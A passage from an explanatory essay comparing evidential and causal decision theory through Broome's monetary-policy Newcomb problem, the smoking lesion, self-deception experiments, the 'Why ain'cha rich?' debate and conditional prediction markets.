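The theory of rational expectations, which underlies the essay, holds that people use all the information they have to forecast what the government will do. Broome (1989) writes in *An economic Newcomb problem* that the theory provides "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". The government is the player and the public is the predictor. In 1982, the economists Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter had already applied Newcomb's problem to expectations about government policy.

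In this illustration, a surprise expansion of the money supply raises employment, while an expected one only raises prices. The worst result comes from holding the money supply steady when everyone expects expansion, because workers have already obtained pay rises that firms cannot afford.

| | Public expects the government to hold | Public expects it to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds | 0 | −2 |
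| Government expands | 1 | −1 |

Expansion is better by 1 whatever the public expects, so CDT recommends it. If the public forecasts correctly 90% of the time, whichever policy the government chooses, EDT gives

- holding: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2
- expanding: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

and so recommends holding. With these payoffs, it does so at any accuracy above 75%. The threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the gain from expanding is half as large as the gain from a favourable expectation, instead of a thousandth.

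Goodhart's law applies to the link between expansion and employment, which collapses when the government tries to exploit it. It does not apply in the same way to the link between the government's policy and the public's forecast, because people keep their forecasts accurate by adapting to what the government is trying to do. If the government reasons its way to expansion, the public will usually have followed the same reasoning and expected it. This adaptation defeats the policy, but EDT's argument against expansion still holds because it relies only on the forecasts being accurate.

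Real governments may still rarely have to choose between the two theories, because they set policy repeatedly. Suppose the public expects this year whatever the government did last year. Expanding now gains 1, but next year the public will expect expansion, which will make either policy worth 2 less. Today's decision causes that loss, so CDT counts it and recommends holding as long as next year matters more than half as much as this one. The theories conflict only in a final year, or for a government that does not care what happens after it leaves office.

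Before deciding, a government can also use surveys and bond prices to find out what people expect. If a survey reliably shows that the public expects a hold, the government's decision is no further evidence about their expectations. EDT then recommends expansion as well, just as it recommends taking both boxes when the player can see the million. The public can foresee this, so such a government will usually find that people expect it to expand. Broome's problem applies fully only when the government must decide once, without knowing clearly what people expect.

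### A population that reasons about the lesion

The lesion does not adapt to people's decisions, but it stays correlated with smoking only as long as it influences who smokes, and that influence might end if people started to reason about the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares noted this for a population that follows EDT. The statistician Sjölander (2026) makes the point more generally in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. The paper's causal model has one variable for the decision theory each person follows and another for what that person believes about the world. Together, these determine whether a follower of EDT or CDT smokes. If everyone followed either EDT or CDT, and the lesion affected neither people's theories nor their beliefs, it would have no influence on smoking. The correlation in the story must therefore come from people who decide in some other way, such as by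 giving in to a craving.

The result depends partly on how Sjölander defines the theories. In his definitions, followers of EDT and CDT maximise average utility in the population, so differences in taste do not affect their choices. If the lesion makes people enjoy smoking more, and each person weighs her own enjoyment, the lesion could still influence the choices of perfectly rational people. Eells and others developed the tickle defence for this case.

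Suppose everyone in the earlier population of 1,000 has the same tastes, has read the original figures, follows EDT and resolves to abstain. If they all succeeded, there would be no smokers to estimate the risk of smoking from, so suppose also that 5% of those with the lesion and 5% of those without it smoke by mistake.

| | Smokers | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| People with the lesion | 10, of whom 5 get cancer | 190, of whom 95 get cancer |
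| People without the lesion | 40, of whom 2 get cancer | 760, of whom 38 get cancer |
| Risk of cancer | 7 in 50, or 14% | 133 in 950, or 14% |

With smoking worth 10 and cancer −100, EDT now gives −4 for smoking and −14 for abstaining, as CDT does. Once people learn the new figures, those who follow EDT should start to smoke. If they do, and 5% abstain by mistake, smokers and abstainers again both have a 14% risk, so EDT still advises smoking. By contrast, the evidence for EDT's original advice to abstain disappears when everyone follows that advice.

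The conflict between the theories returns if mistakes depend on the lesion. Suppose everyone resolves to abstain, but 20% of people with the lesion smoke anyway, compared with 5% of the rest. There are then 80 smokers, of whom 22 get cancer, and 920 abstainers, of whom 118 do. Their cancer risks are 27.5% and about 12.8%, so EDT assigns −17.5 to smoking and about −12.8 to abstaining, and it recommends abstaining even though everyone is already trying to abstain.

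The same pull towards cigarettes can also lead EDT to endorse smoking. Suppose everyone instead resolves to smoke, and the lesion makes people less likely to forget, so that 5% of people with it abstain by mistake, compared with 20% of people without it. Smokers now have a 15.3% risk of cancer and abstainers a 7.65% risk. The gap is too small to outweigh the pleasure of smoking, and EDT assigns smoking a value of −5.3 and abstaining a value of −7.65. So EDT endorses abstaining when everyone intends to abstain and smoking when everyone intends to smoke, much as more than one public forecast about a bank can come true. CDT recommends smoking in both cases, because the lesion and the effects of smoking are the same.

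An evidentialist does not have to accept these frequencies as her own probabilities. In a population that has resolved to abstain, everyone who smokes does so through a lapse in self-control. The cancer rate among these smokers may not be evidence about someone who thinks the matter through and smokes on purpose. She has to judge whether the lesion could have influenced her deliberation, just as it weakened the other smokers' resolve. Sjölander allows for this, since one can add arrows to his model from the lesion to a person's decision theory or beliefs. In Neal's altered story, where the lesion inclines people to follow CDT, the original correlation could persist even if the whole population reasoned carefully, because the lesion would influence which arguments they found convincing.

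### A symptom mistaken for a cause

People can also sustain a correlation by acting on a mistake about it. The economist Ran Spiegler gave an example called the dieter's dilemma in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016). A diet lowers the level of some chemical in the blood, and so does good health. The chemical has no effect on health, but the dieter believes that it does:

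```
in fact:           diet  →  chemical  ←  health

dieter's belief:   diet  →  chemical  →  health
```

Suppose half of all people are healthy and half are ill, whatever they eat, and the chemical is high in ill people who do not diet and low in everyone else. When almost nobody diets, everyone with a low level is healthy and everyone with a high level is ill. The dieter reasons that a diet guarantees a low level and a low level guarantees health, so dieting seems to raise the chance of being healthy from 50% to 100%.

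As more people diet, more of those with a low level are ill, so the correlation between the chemical and health weakens, but it never disappears. Even if nearly everyone diets, the few people with a high level are all ill, while half of those with a low level are healthy. The dieter therefore estimates a 50% chance of health with the diet. Without it, she estimates 25%, because she has a 50% chance of a low level and half of the people with a low level are healthy. The apparent benefit has fallen from 50 percentage points to 25, although the real benefit is zero.

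If people consider the trouble of dieting as bad as a 40-percentage-point drop in their chance of health, a quarter of them will diet. Out of 1,000 people, 625 then have a low level, and 500 of those, or 80%, are healthy. Dieting seems to offer an 80% chance of health and not dieting a 40% chance, so the apparent benefit equals the trouble. If more people dieted, the benefit would look too small to justify the trouble, and if fewer did, it would look larger and more people would start dieting. People who act on the correlation therefore weaken it only until acting on it no longer seems worthwhile.

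EDT does better than one might expect in this case. Half of dieters and half of non-dieters are healthy, so anyone who conditions on the diet itself finds no reason to diet. The mistaken dieter is following CDT with the wrong causal graph. She could discover her error by comparing dieters with non-dieters, but she looks only at the chemical and infers the rest from her beliefs about causes.

Machine-learning systems can make a related mistake when they optimise a proxy. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a system that learns from data without accounting for their causal structure can end up with a proxy that departs from the true goal. They distinguish three causal structures, including one where the proxy and the goal have a common cause.

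### People who act for a good sign

Psychologists have tested whether people choose acts for what those acts indicate. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear. The students then heard an invented medical story in which some people are born with a heart condition that shortens life, and exercise reveals who has it by changing how well they tolerate cold. The experimenters told some students that higher tolerance after exercise went with a long life, and told the others that lower tolerance did. Everyone then rode an exercise bike for a minute and repeated the test.

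According to *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010), most of the students changed their tolerance in whichever direction meant good news. The two groups had been told opposite stories, so exercise or practice alone could not explain why they moved in different directions. Nothing the students did in the second test could change the heart they were born with, so CDT gave them no reason to endure extra pain.

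The students' behavior does not establish that they were following EDT. The story linked the heart to how exercise affects tolerance. If a student grits her teeth to stay in longer, the extra seconds come from her effort, so anyone who knew this would learn little about her heart from them. EDT would therefore recommend the effort only if she didn't know she was making it.

Most of the students denied having tried. Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of them believed their own denials while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had tried. The philosopher Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that the hidden belief is not needed to explain this. A student's wish for a healthy heart could lead her both to hold on and not to notice that she was doing so. Most people assume that they cannot control their pain threshold, which would have made the denial easier. Both explanations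 imply that the students took comfort from the result only because they were unaware of what had produced it.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe such behaviour with a formula that resembles EDT's. An act x has a direct value u, and it also brings news about a hidden trait θ, such as the state of the person's heart:

V(x) = u(x, θ*) + λ × Σ v(θ) × P(θ | x)

Here θ* is the person's actual trait, v(θ) is how pleasant or painful it would be to discover that she has trait θ, and λ is the weight she gives to such news. v measures the value of learning that she has a healthy heart, whereas EDT would count the value of having one. Someone could therefore choose as this formula describes while knowing that her act won't affect how long she lives.

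The formula does not specify what she should infer once she knows she is acting for the sake of the news. Suppose half of people have a healthy heart and the rest have a heart condition, and that 80% of the healthy group naturally hold on longer after exercise, compared with 20% of the others. Holding on longer then makes a student 80% confident that her heart is healthy, and letting go makes her 20% confident. Now suppose everyone tries to hold on, and all succeed except one in ten of those with the condition. Someone who holds on should be only about 53% confident that her heart is healthy, barely more than the initial 50%, while someone who lets go can be sure she has the condition.

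The good news has almost vanished, but the gap between the two acts has shrunk only from 60 percentage points to 53. A student who fully understands the situation still has nearly as strong a motive to hold on, because she now wants to avoid bad news. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's model of what people say about themselves allows for something similar. Awareness makes a self-deceptive statement less convincing to the person making it, but she may still make it. In their experiment, people categorised items and judged their own performance, and financial incentives affected how much they deceived themselves. Confidence was highest among people who deceived themselves moderately, presumably without realising it.

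Later experiments extended the cold-water study. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) told women that their tolerance of pain indicated how good their skin would be. The women shifted their tolerance in the favourable direction, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. A second experiment found the same pattern when success in finding hidden pictures was supposed to indicate self-control. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people partly believe they freely chose an act and partly believe something outside their control produced it, and then favour whichever explanation is more flattering. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) proposed that people can do this only when the situation is vague enough to allow both explanations, and tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

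These studies used different tasks, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. They also concern acts that a person could mistake for a symptom. When people know that they are making a choice, they seem to reason more like causalists. In the first two of four experiments in Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, participants based their choices on the causal structure of a situation rather than the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices much as they treated interventions. This fits the earlier proposal in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006) that people deliberate by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model.

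Newcomb's problem is harder to explain in this way. Nobody would mistake taking a box for an involuntary reaction to cold, yet most participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment took only one box. Perhaps they believed that the computer program had anticipated their deliberate choice, which nothing does in an ordinary common-cause case. If so, people may distinguish correlations that a deliberate choice would break from those it would not.

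### Voting as evidence about other voters

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates about an imaginary election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of student notes, there were two parties with 4 million supporters each, and 4 million independents. Some students read that the independents would decide the result, and the others read that it depended on which party got more of its own supporters to vote. A single vote had the same causal effect in both cases, but the students were more likely to say they would vote if they had read that supporters' turnout was decisive. Saying that one would vote in an imaginary election takes no effort, so this is weak evidence about what people do in a real one.

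The voters have a better evidential argument than the students in the cold water. Suppose a supporter thinks that turnout in her party is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, and that the party will win only if it is 60%. If she regards herself as a typical supporter, she can reason like the resident of Toronto in Neal's impersonal problem. Her party has a 60% chance of winning given that she votes and a 40% chance given that she stays at home. This correlation holds even though she knows she is choosing.

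The argument depends on her being typical, and reasoning this way may make her less so. If she votes because she has worked out that voting would be good news, her decision is evidence mainly about supporters who would be persuaded by the same argument, and much less about those who vote out of habit. Even so, if 1% of the party's supporters think as she does, her decision is evidence about 40,000 votes. Those votes could decide a close election, although they would produce far less than the 20-point difference she began with.

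### What maintains the correlation

Someone using EDT can ask what maintains a correlation, and whether that mechanism would still work for a person reasoning as she is now, before deciding whether to trust it. In Broome's problem, the public maintains the correlation by working out what the government will do, so further reasoning by the government does not break it. In the first version of the lesion population, only the habits of unreflective people maintained the correlation, so it disappeared when everyone began to reason.

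A correlation can survive being acted on with one predictor but not with another that has the same record. Take a group in which 5% of people one-box. A predictor who looks only at group membership will forecast two-boxing for all of them. If one member is persuaded by a book defending EDT and takes one box, she will find it empty, because the predictor knew nothing about her reading. Suppose the book then becomes so popular that 60% of the group would one-box, and the predictor studies the group again. Everyone in it now gets the million, including members who never opened the book and take both boxes. The new forecast reflects the change in the group's reasoning, but the predictor still has no information about any one member's. If a member knows how the forecast works, EDT implies that she should take both boxes, as it does for the philosophy student in the story that Neal criticises.

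A predictor who interviewed players at length, and noticed which arguments persuaded them, might foresee that a particular player would work out that one-boxing would be good news and change her mind. The correlation could then hold for her as well as it had for earlier players, depending on how much of her reasoning the predictor could anticipate. A record of predicting people who chose quickly would be poor evidence of how well the predictor could anticipate someone who spent a week on the problem.

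A correlation can also survive reflection because its cause influences the person's reasoning, as in Neal's altered story. A woman who adopts CDT because the lesion makes its arguments appealing is more likely than average to get cancer. But if she adopts it because a university happened to assign her to a class taught by a causalist, her choice to smoke may be no evidence of whether she has the lesion. She often couldn't tell which had happened, and EDT would then require her to weigh both possibilities.

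Causalists can use the same questions to decide whether a correlation will persist. A causalist finance minister in Broome's one-off problem could accept that the public has probably foreseen her decision, and that it would have foreseen the opposite decision just as well. She would still expand the money supply, because workers have already agreed on their wages and holding back now would only cause a recession.

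## Whether the richer choosers were the more rational

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars, and two-boxers usually leave with a thousand. Evidentialists like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they are not rich. This "Why ain'cha rich?" challenge is the best-known argument for EDT. A version from Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, has four steps:

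1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone facing the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers average 900,000 dollars and two-boxers 101,000. Causalists accept these figures but dispute whether they show what a player should do. The argument could add the principle that people should choose the act with the highest expected return. But Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the expected return here is conditional on the act, so the principle is just EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer on average,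 and the best explanation is supposedly that they choose rationally.

### Unequal opportunities

Gibbard and Harper gave the standard causalist reply, which is that the predictor reserves the riches for people who choose irrationally. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), describing the irrational choice as "richly pre-rewarded". A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have got more than 1,000 dollars, whereas a one-boxer who finds the million could have had 1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

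Wells illustrates the reply with a game in which an observer looks at the player's eyes and puts the million in the opaque box only if they are blue. A blue-eyed player always takes one box and a green-eyed player always takes both. The blue-eyed player becomes far richer despite throwing away 1,000 dollars each time, and the green-eyed player could not have done better. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. Like blue eyes, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth without implying that they chose well.

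The eye-colour game proves that richer players are not always more rational, but it does not show that EDT rests on confusing wealth with rationality. A player who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the money from her choice, so under EDT she takes both boxes, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, the player doesn't know whether she has the rewarded property, and her choice is evidence about it.

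The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2018 that this leaves the two sides deadlocked. On his account, comparing two groups' winnings is fair only if their circumstances differ only in their choices and in what those choices make a difference to. If making a difference means causing, the contents of the opaque box give the one-boxers an unfair advantage. If it means providing evidence, the contents are among the things the choice makes a difference to, so the comparison is fair. The argument therefore defeats CDT only for someone who already rejects the causal reading.

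Ahmed's (2019) *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* gives another argument against the causalist reply. In a Frankfurt case, a hidden controller would force a person to act in a certain way if she were about to do anything else, but she acts that way of her own accord, so the controller never steps in. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that she had no opportunity to act otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this description cannot also say that the two-boxers who made a thousand never had an opportunity to make more. This is a problem for causalists who accept the usual description of Frankfurt cases, but others can reject it.

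Causalists can also propose a different measure of success. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a debate in which a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. Taking both boxes does better by this standard because it adds 1,000 dollars to what the player would otherwise have received. An evidentialist will object that this measure counts only what the act causes, and that whether only this should count is the point in dispute.

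### A game with a fair coin

Wells looked for a game in which everyone has the same opportunities but followers of EDT still end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for 6,000 dollars or an invoice for 4,000. The player must take the box, either for free or for 3,000 dollars. Paying has no effect on what is inside.

After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay, and then sets a light:

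- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects her to pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, then once she has looked, EDT values her options as follows.

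| | Light is on | Light is off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected her to, and the light could then be on only if the box contains the cheque. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice. Paying is therefore better news, as it is when the light is off. Before she looks, however, taking the box for free is worth 1,000 dollars on average and paying for it is worth −2,000. An evidentialist who foresees how she will reason once she has seen the light therefore pays the fee, takes the box for free, and loses 1,000 dollars on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains 1,000 dollars on average, even though both find the cheque half the time.

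The figures show Simpson's paradox. Payers do better than non-payers whether the light is on or off, but they do much worse overall because they see it on only a quarter of the time, while non-payers see it on three-quarters of the time. An evidentialist can say that someone who has seen whether the light is on should compare herself only with others who saw the same thing. Ahmed and Price had objected similarly to an earlier example by Frank Arntzenius, in which causalists supposedly do better. They argued that the example averaged the returns over the wrong population of acts and was subtly incoherent. But this reply does not justify the evidentialist's first decision in Wells's game, when she pays $2,000 to avoid free information.

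She could avoid the loss by binding herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that causalists end up richer without binding themselves to anything, so being unable to bind themselves cannot explain why evidentialists do worse.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed argues that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which the claim is true, and that in four problems that could be built from the example, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT. According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, the complaint is that the two players start with different evidence, because each knows which theory she will use later. Weatherson replies that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one. If different expectations make the comparison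 unfair, the original argument against CDT fails as well.

Weatherson also offers a game designed to avoid Ahmed's complaint. A player sees how a fair coin landed and publicly says "up" or "down". A demon, who has already predicted her strategy for both results, hears this and guesses how the coin landed. Her payoffs are as follows.

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says "up" | 40 | 400 |
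| Heads, and she says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "down", because the demon will have foreseen that answer and will guess correctly, and the chooser will get 44. But the answers of someone who follows EDT then always reveal how the coin landed, so she never wins the 400 and averages 42. A follower of Gallow's causal theory says "up" both times, so the demon learns nothing about the coin and guesses at random, and she averages 127.

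Weatherson does not think this is a reason to reject EDT. If the 400 prize were less than 60, EDT would have the higher average, but its size is irrelevant to a player who has already seen tails. Average winnings therefore measure which theory it would have been best to adopt before the coin landed, and that is not the basis for choosing acts under either EDT or Gallow's theory.

### Two boxes for sale

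*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causalist loses money on average although he could have walked away. A seller offers two boxes at 1 dollar each, and the causalist may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and he cannot randomise his choice.

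Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains the money. The purchase is worth

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 dollars

so EDT advises him to buy nothing. CDT uses his probabilities before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. That box is worth at least 1.50 dollars by CDT's calculation, and buying it seems to bring a profit of at least 50 cents. As soon as he has paid, he will agree with the seller that it is probably empty.

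The loss can also be certain. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects to follow CDT on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so by CDT he should pay. He then loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This resembles Wells's game with the theories reversed, since the causalist now pays to avoid a decision he expects to make badly.

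The usual causalist reply to the wealth argument works less well here. A two-boxer who finds an empty box can say that she never had a chance of getting the million, but the buyer could have kept his dollar, and at least one of the boxes always contains $3.

A causalist can still argue that people who refuse to buy turn down an even better opportunity. When the seller correctly predicts a refusal, both boxes are full. If her mistakes are split evenly between the other two predictions, a given box is full 87.5% of the time when someone refuses. Buying it would have gained that person $1.63 on average, whereas a buyer loses only 25 cents on average. Gallow's rule, under which Paul should not press the psychopath button, therefore recommends buying a box. This defence is consistent, but it requires a causalist to accept that a seller can make money from him as often as she likes.

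The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens another reply, that nobody could predict a causalist well enough. If she is right only 51% of the time about which box he will buy, she can put $2.02 in a box instead of $3. He values at least one box at $1.01 or more, but the box he buys holds 99 cents on average. People are evidently somewhat predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

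Tossing a coin would make the buyer less predictable, but CDT never strictly prefers this to buying the box that seems best, and the seller could empty both boxes whenever she saw him toss a coin. It would be odd for a causalist to reply instead that CDT was never meant for such cases, since its defenders developed it largely in response to Newcomb's problem.

Some causalists might prefer to change the theory. Jeffrey's requirement that a decision be ratifiable does not help, because whatever the buyer decides, some other option then looks better. A version of CDT on which the buyer chooses a whole plan in advance would keep him from paying on Monday, but he would still buy a box when there is only one decision to make. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a more promising change, in which the buyer uses two sets of probabilities instead of one. The first box is probably empty on one set and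 the second is probably empty on the other, and he judges each purchase by whichever set makes it look worse. He then buys nothing, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that he buys neither box even though he knows that at least one is full.

Other causalists have already given up the principle that one should never choose a dominated act. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject it and instead defend two-boxing with a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximising actual value. On their view, an argument against dominance does not by itself support taking one box.

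### Acts, dispositions and theories

A disposition to perform an act can be worth having even when the act itself is a mistake. This is why a follower of CDT would sign a contract to take only one box if it were offered before the predictor examined her, but not if it were offered after the boxes had been set up. *Newcomb University* includes a reply of this kind among those open to causalists, who can agree that it is sometimes worth turning oneself into a different sort of person. Spohn and the defenders of FDT object to separating the act from the disposition or procedure that produces it.

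A teacher or a government may also be able to influence which decision theory other people follow. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can set the theory for a whole population, perhaps through education, and wants the highest average payoff. In the paper's notation, U(d) is the payoff a person would get if her decision theory were set to d, and the policy-maker compares E(U(d)) across theories.

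Sjölander first proves a general result. If people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and the theory influences payoffs only through the acts it recommends, CDT does at least as well as EDT. A third theory, on which each person maximises her own payoff instead of the population's average, does at least as well as any other. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because a person's theory may affect the prediction as well as her choice:

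```
decision theory  →  choice  →  payoff

decision theory  →  prediction  →  payoff
```

Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Suppose the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. Let q(EDT) and q(CDT) be the chances that the predictor expects two-boxing under each policy. The average payoffs are then

- EDT for everyone: z × (1 − q(EDT))
- CDT for everyone: x + z × (1 − q(CDT))

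CDT has the higher average when

q(CDT) − q(EDT) < x / z

With the usual prizes, x / z is 0.001. Suppose the predictor would expect 60% of people to take both boxes if everyone followed EDT. The average payoff would then be $400,000. If everyone switched to CDT, the average would rise to $401,000 if the predictions stayed the same, but fall to $391,000 if the switch raised the share of two-box predictions to 61%.

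The result depends on whether the predictor responds to the theory people use. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education would make the same forecasts after a policy that changed how everyone reasoned, so people would get 1,000 dollars more by following CDT. A predictor who notices effects of the theory, for example in people's eye movements or brain activity, could change its forecasts in response to the policy. The two predictors might have had the same track record before the policy. EDT recommends one-boxing when the probability of a two-box prediction is more than 0.001 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. The policy-maker's threshold is also 0.001, but it applies to how much the theory *changes* that probability.

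An evidentialist can object to the case in which the predictor does not respond. Sjölander assumes that followers of EDT rely on the correlation from the original population. If everyone took one box and the predictor still expected 60% of them to take both, most predictions would be wrong. People who knew this would no longer regard one-boxing as good news, so they should take both boxes under EDT too.

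The best policy may not be the one either theory recommends. Sjölander also considers rules that tell people to take both boxes with some probability. If the predictor put the million in the box for everyone who was more likely than not to take one box, the best rule would be to take both boxes just under half the time, for an average payoff of almost 1,000,500 dollars. This doesn't work in Nozick's version of the problem, where the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises.

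A causalist can accept all these calculations, since they concern what a change of theory would cause. If the predictor responds strongly enough, then by CDT's standards the policy-maker should teach EDT. But the policy takes effect before the prediction, and once the boxes are filled it is too late for a player to make use of it. Neal also specifies that only the money from a single game counts, so the player has no reason to set an example for later players. A causalist teacher could teach her pupils to take one box, be glad that they became millionaires, and still think that each of them should have taken the extra thousand.

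## Choosing by conditional prediction markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed making decisions with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens. A price of 40 cents suggests that traders as a group consider the event about 40% likely. A government or company that used this method would risk choosing an option because it usually goes with good outcomes, without checking whether it causes them.

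In a decision market, an organisation opens a separate market for each option, where traders bet on what will happen if the organisation takes that option. It then takes the option with the best price, cancels the bets in the other markets and returns the money. Hanson described decision markets in 1999, and he calls the idea futarchy when a government uses it. Voters would choose the goals, and market prices would determine which policies to adopt. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, if Hanson had the money he would create markets in the share prices of large American companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter.

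In a conditional prediction market, bets count only if the organisation chooses a given option, so the market rewards traders for predicting what happens when it chooses that option. The price therefore estimates P(outcome | decision), but working out what the option would achieve requires P(outcome | do(decision)).

### A dismissal that reveals something else

In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight imagined that a billionaire had just bought a company with a terrible chief executive. According to rumour, the new owner hates the chief executive and wants to ruin the company out of spite. Firing the chief executive would be good for the company, but it would also suggest that the rumour is true.

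Suppose the owner has a 20% chance of being hostile. A hostile owner is 90% likely to dismiss the chief executive, and will do damage that lowers the share price by 40 dollars whether or not the dismissal happens. A non-hostile owner is 10% likely to dismiss the chief executive and will do no damage. Without the damage, a share would be worth 100 dollars under the present chief executive and 105 dollars under a replacement.

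| | Chief executive dismissed | Chief executive stays |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the owner is hostile, given the decision | 69% | 3% |
| Expected share price, given the decision | $77 | $99 |
| Expected share price if an intervention set the decision | $97 | $92 |

The dismissal would add 5 dollars to the share price, but the market prices would make it look about 22 dollars worse than keeping the chief executive. The traders have not made a mistake, because anyone who ignored the owner's motives and paid 97 dollars for a share conditional on dismissal would lose about 20 dollars on average if the dismissal went ahead.

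In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson had already named this problem decision selection bias and noted that it was related to Newcomb's problem. This bias can arise when traders think the decision makers will use information that the traders lack.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which all traders have the same information. They bet on whether North Korea will attack the United States with a nuclear weapon, conditional on Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush winning the presidency. There are seven equally likely possibilities. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them, and Clinton wins in two of those. He loses power in the other three, and Clinton wins in one. An attack happens in two of the seven, once under each president, and would happen in those two whoever won. The chance of an attack is 1/3 given a Clinton victory and 1/4 given a Bush victory,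 but 2/7 under an intervention to elect either of them. Anders_H concluded that people who follow CDT cannot use prices in such markets to make decisions.

Caspar Oesterheld made a similar point in his 2017 essay *Futarchy implements evidential decision theory*. Suppose a market decided how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, and a reliable predictor had already forecast its choice. A contract paying whatever the boxes yield would be worth nearly a million dollars conditional on one-boxing, and not much more than a thousand conditional on two-boxing. The market would take one box even if every trader were a causalist, because traders profit by correctly predicting the yield given each choice.

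### The two-coin market

Anders_H thought the problem would disappear if the government promised to let the market alone decide. In 2025 Dynomight described a case in which this does not help, and Bolton Bailey set it up as a real market on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money. The rules were as follows:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads. Otherwise it always lands tails.
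- A day before the market closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is.
- At the close, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and its contracts pay a dollar for heads. Bets on the other coin are cancelled.

Anyone choosing a coin before the reveal should prefer coin A. But *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the website's newsletter, reports that traders soon pushed the price of coin B to 90 cents. Another user created more markets linked to the two coins to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

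A buyer of coin B has some protection against a bad result. If it always lands tails, its price will probably collapse after the reveal, and the buyer will get a refund. Let q be the chance of this refund if B always lands tails, and assume that B is certain to be flipped if it always lands heads. Someone who pays x for a contract then receives

- 1 dollar with probability 0.59
- x back with probability 0.41 × q
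- nothing with probability 0.41 × (1 − q)

The buyer breaks even on average when x = 0.59 + 0.41 × q × x, which gives

x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41 × q)

Without refunds, the break-even price is 59 cents. With refunds, if q is above about 4%, the break-even price exceeds the 60 cents that coin A is worth. If traders price the contract to break even, a price of 90 cents implies that q is 84%.

The formula also gives P(heads | coin B is flipped). On these assumptions, 90 cents was an accurate estimate of that probability, because a coin that always landed tails would probably not have been flipped. But 90 cents was a poor estimate of P(heads | do(flip coin B)), which was still 59%.

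Coin B turned out to be an always-heads coin, so its price never had to collapse, and nobody found out whether traders would have abandoned an always-tails coin in the final day. Traders were also betting only play money. They did behave as Dynomight had predicted, but we can't tell from a single run whether 84% was the right figure.

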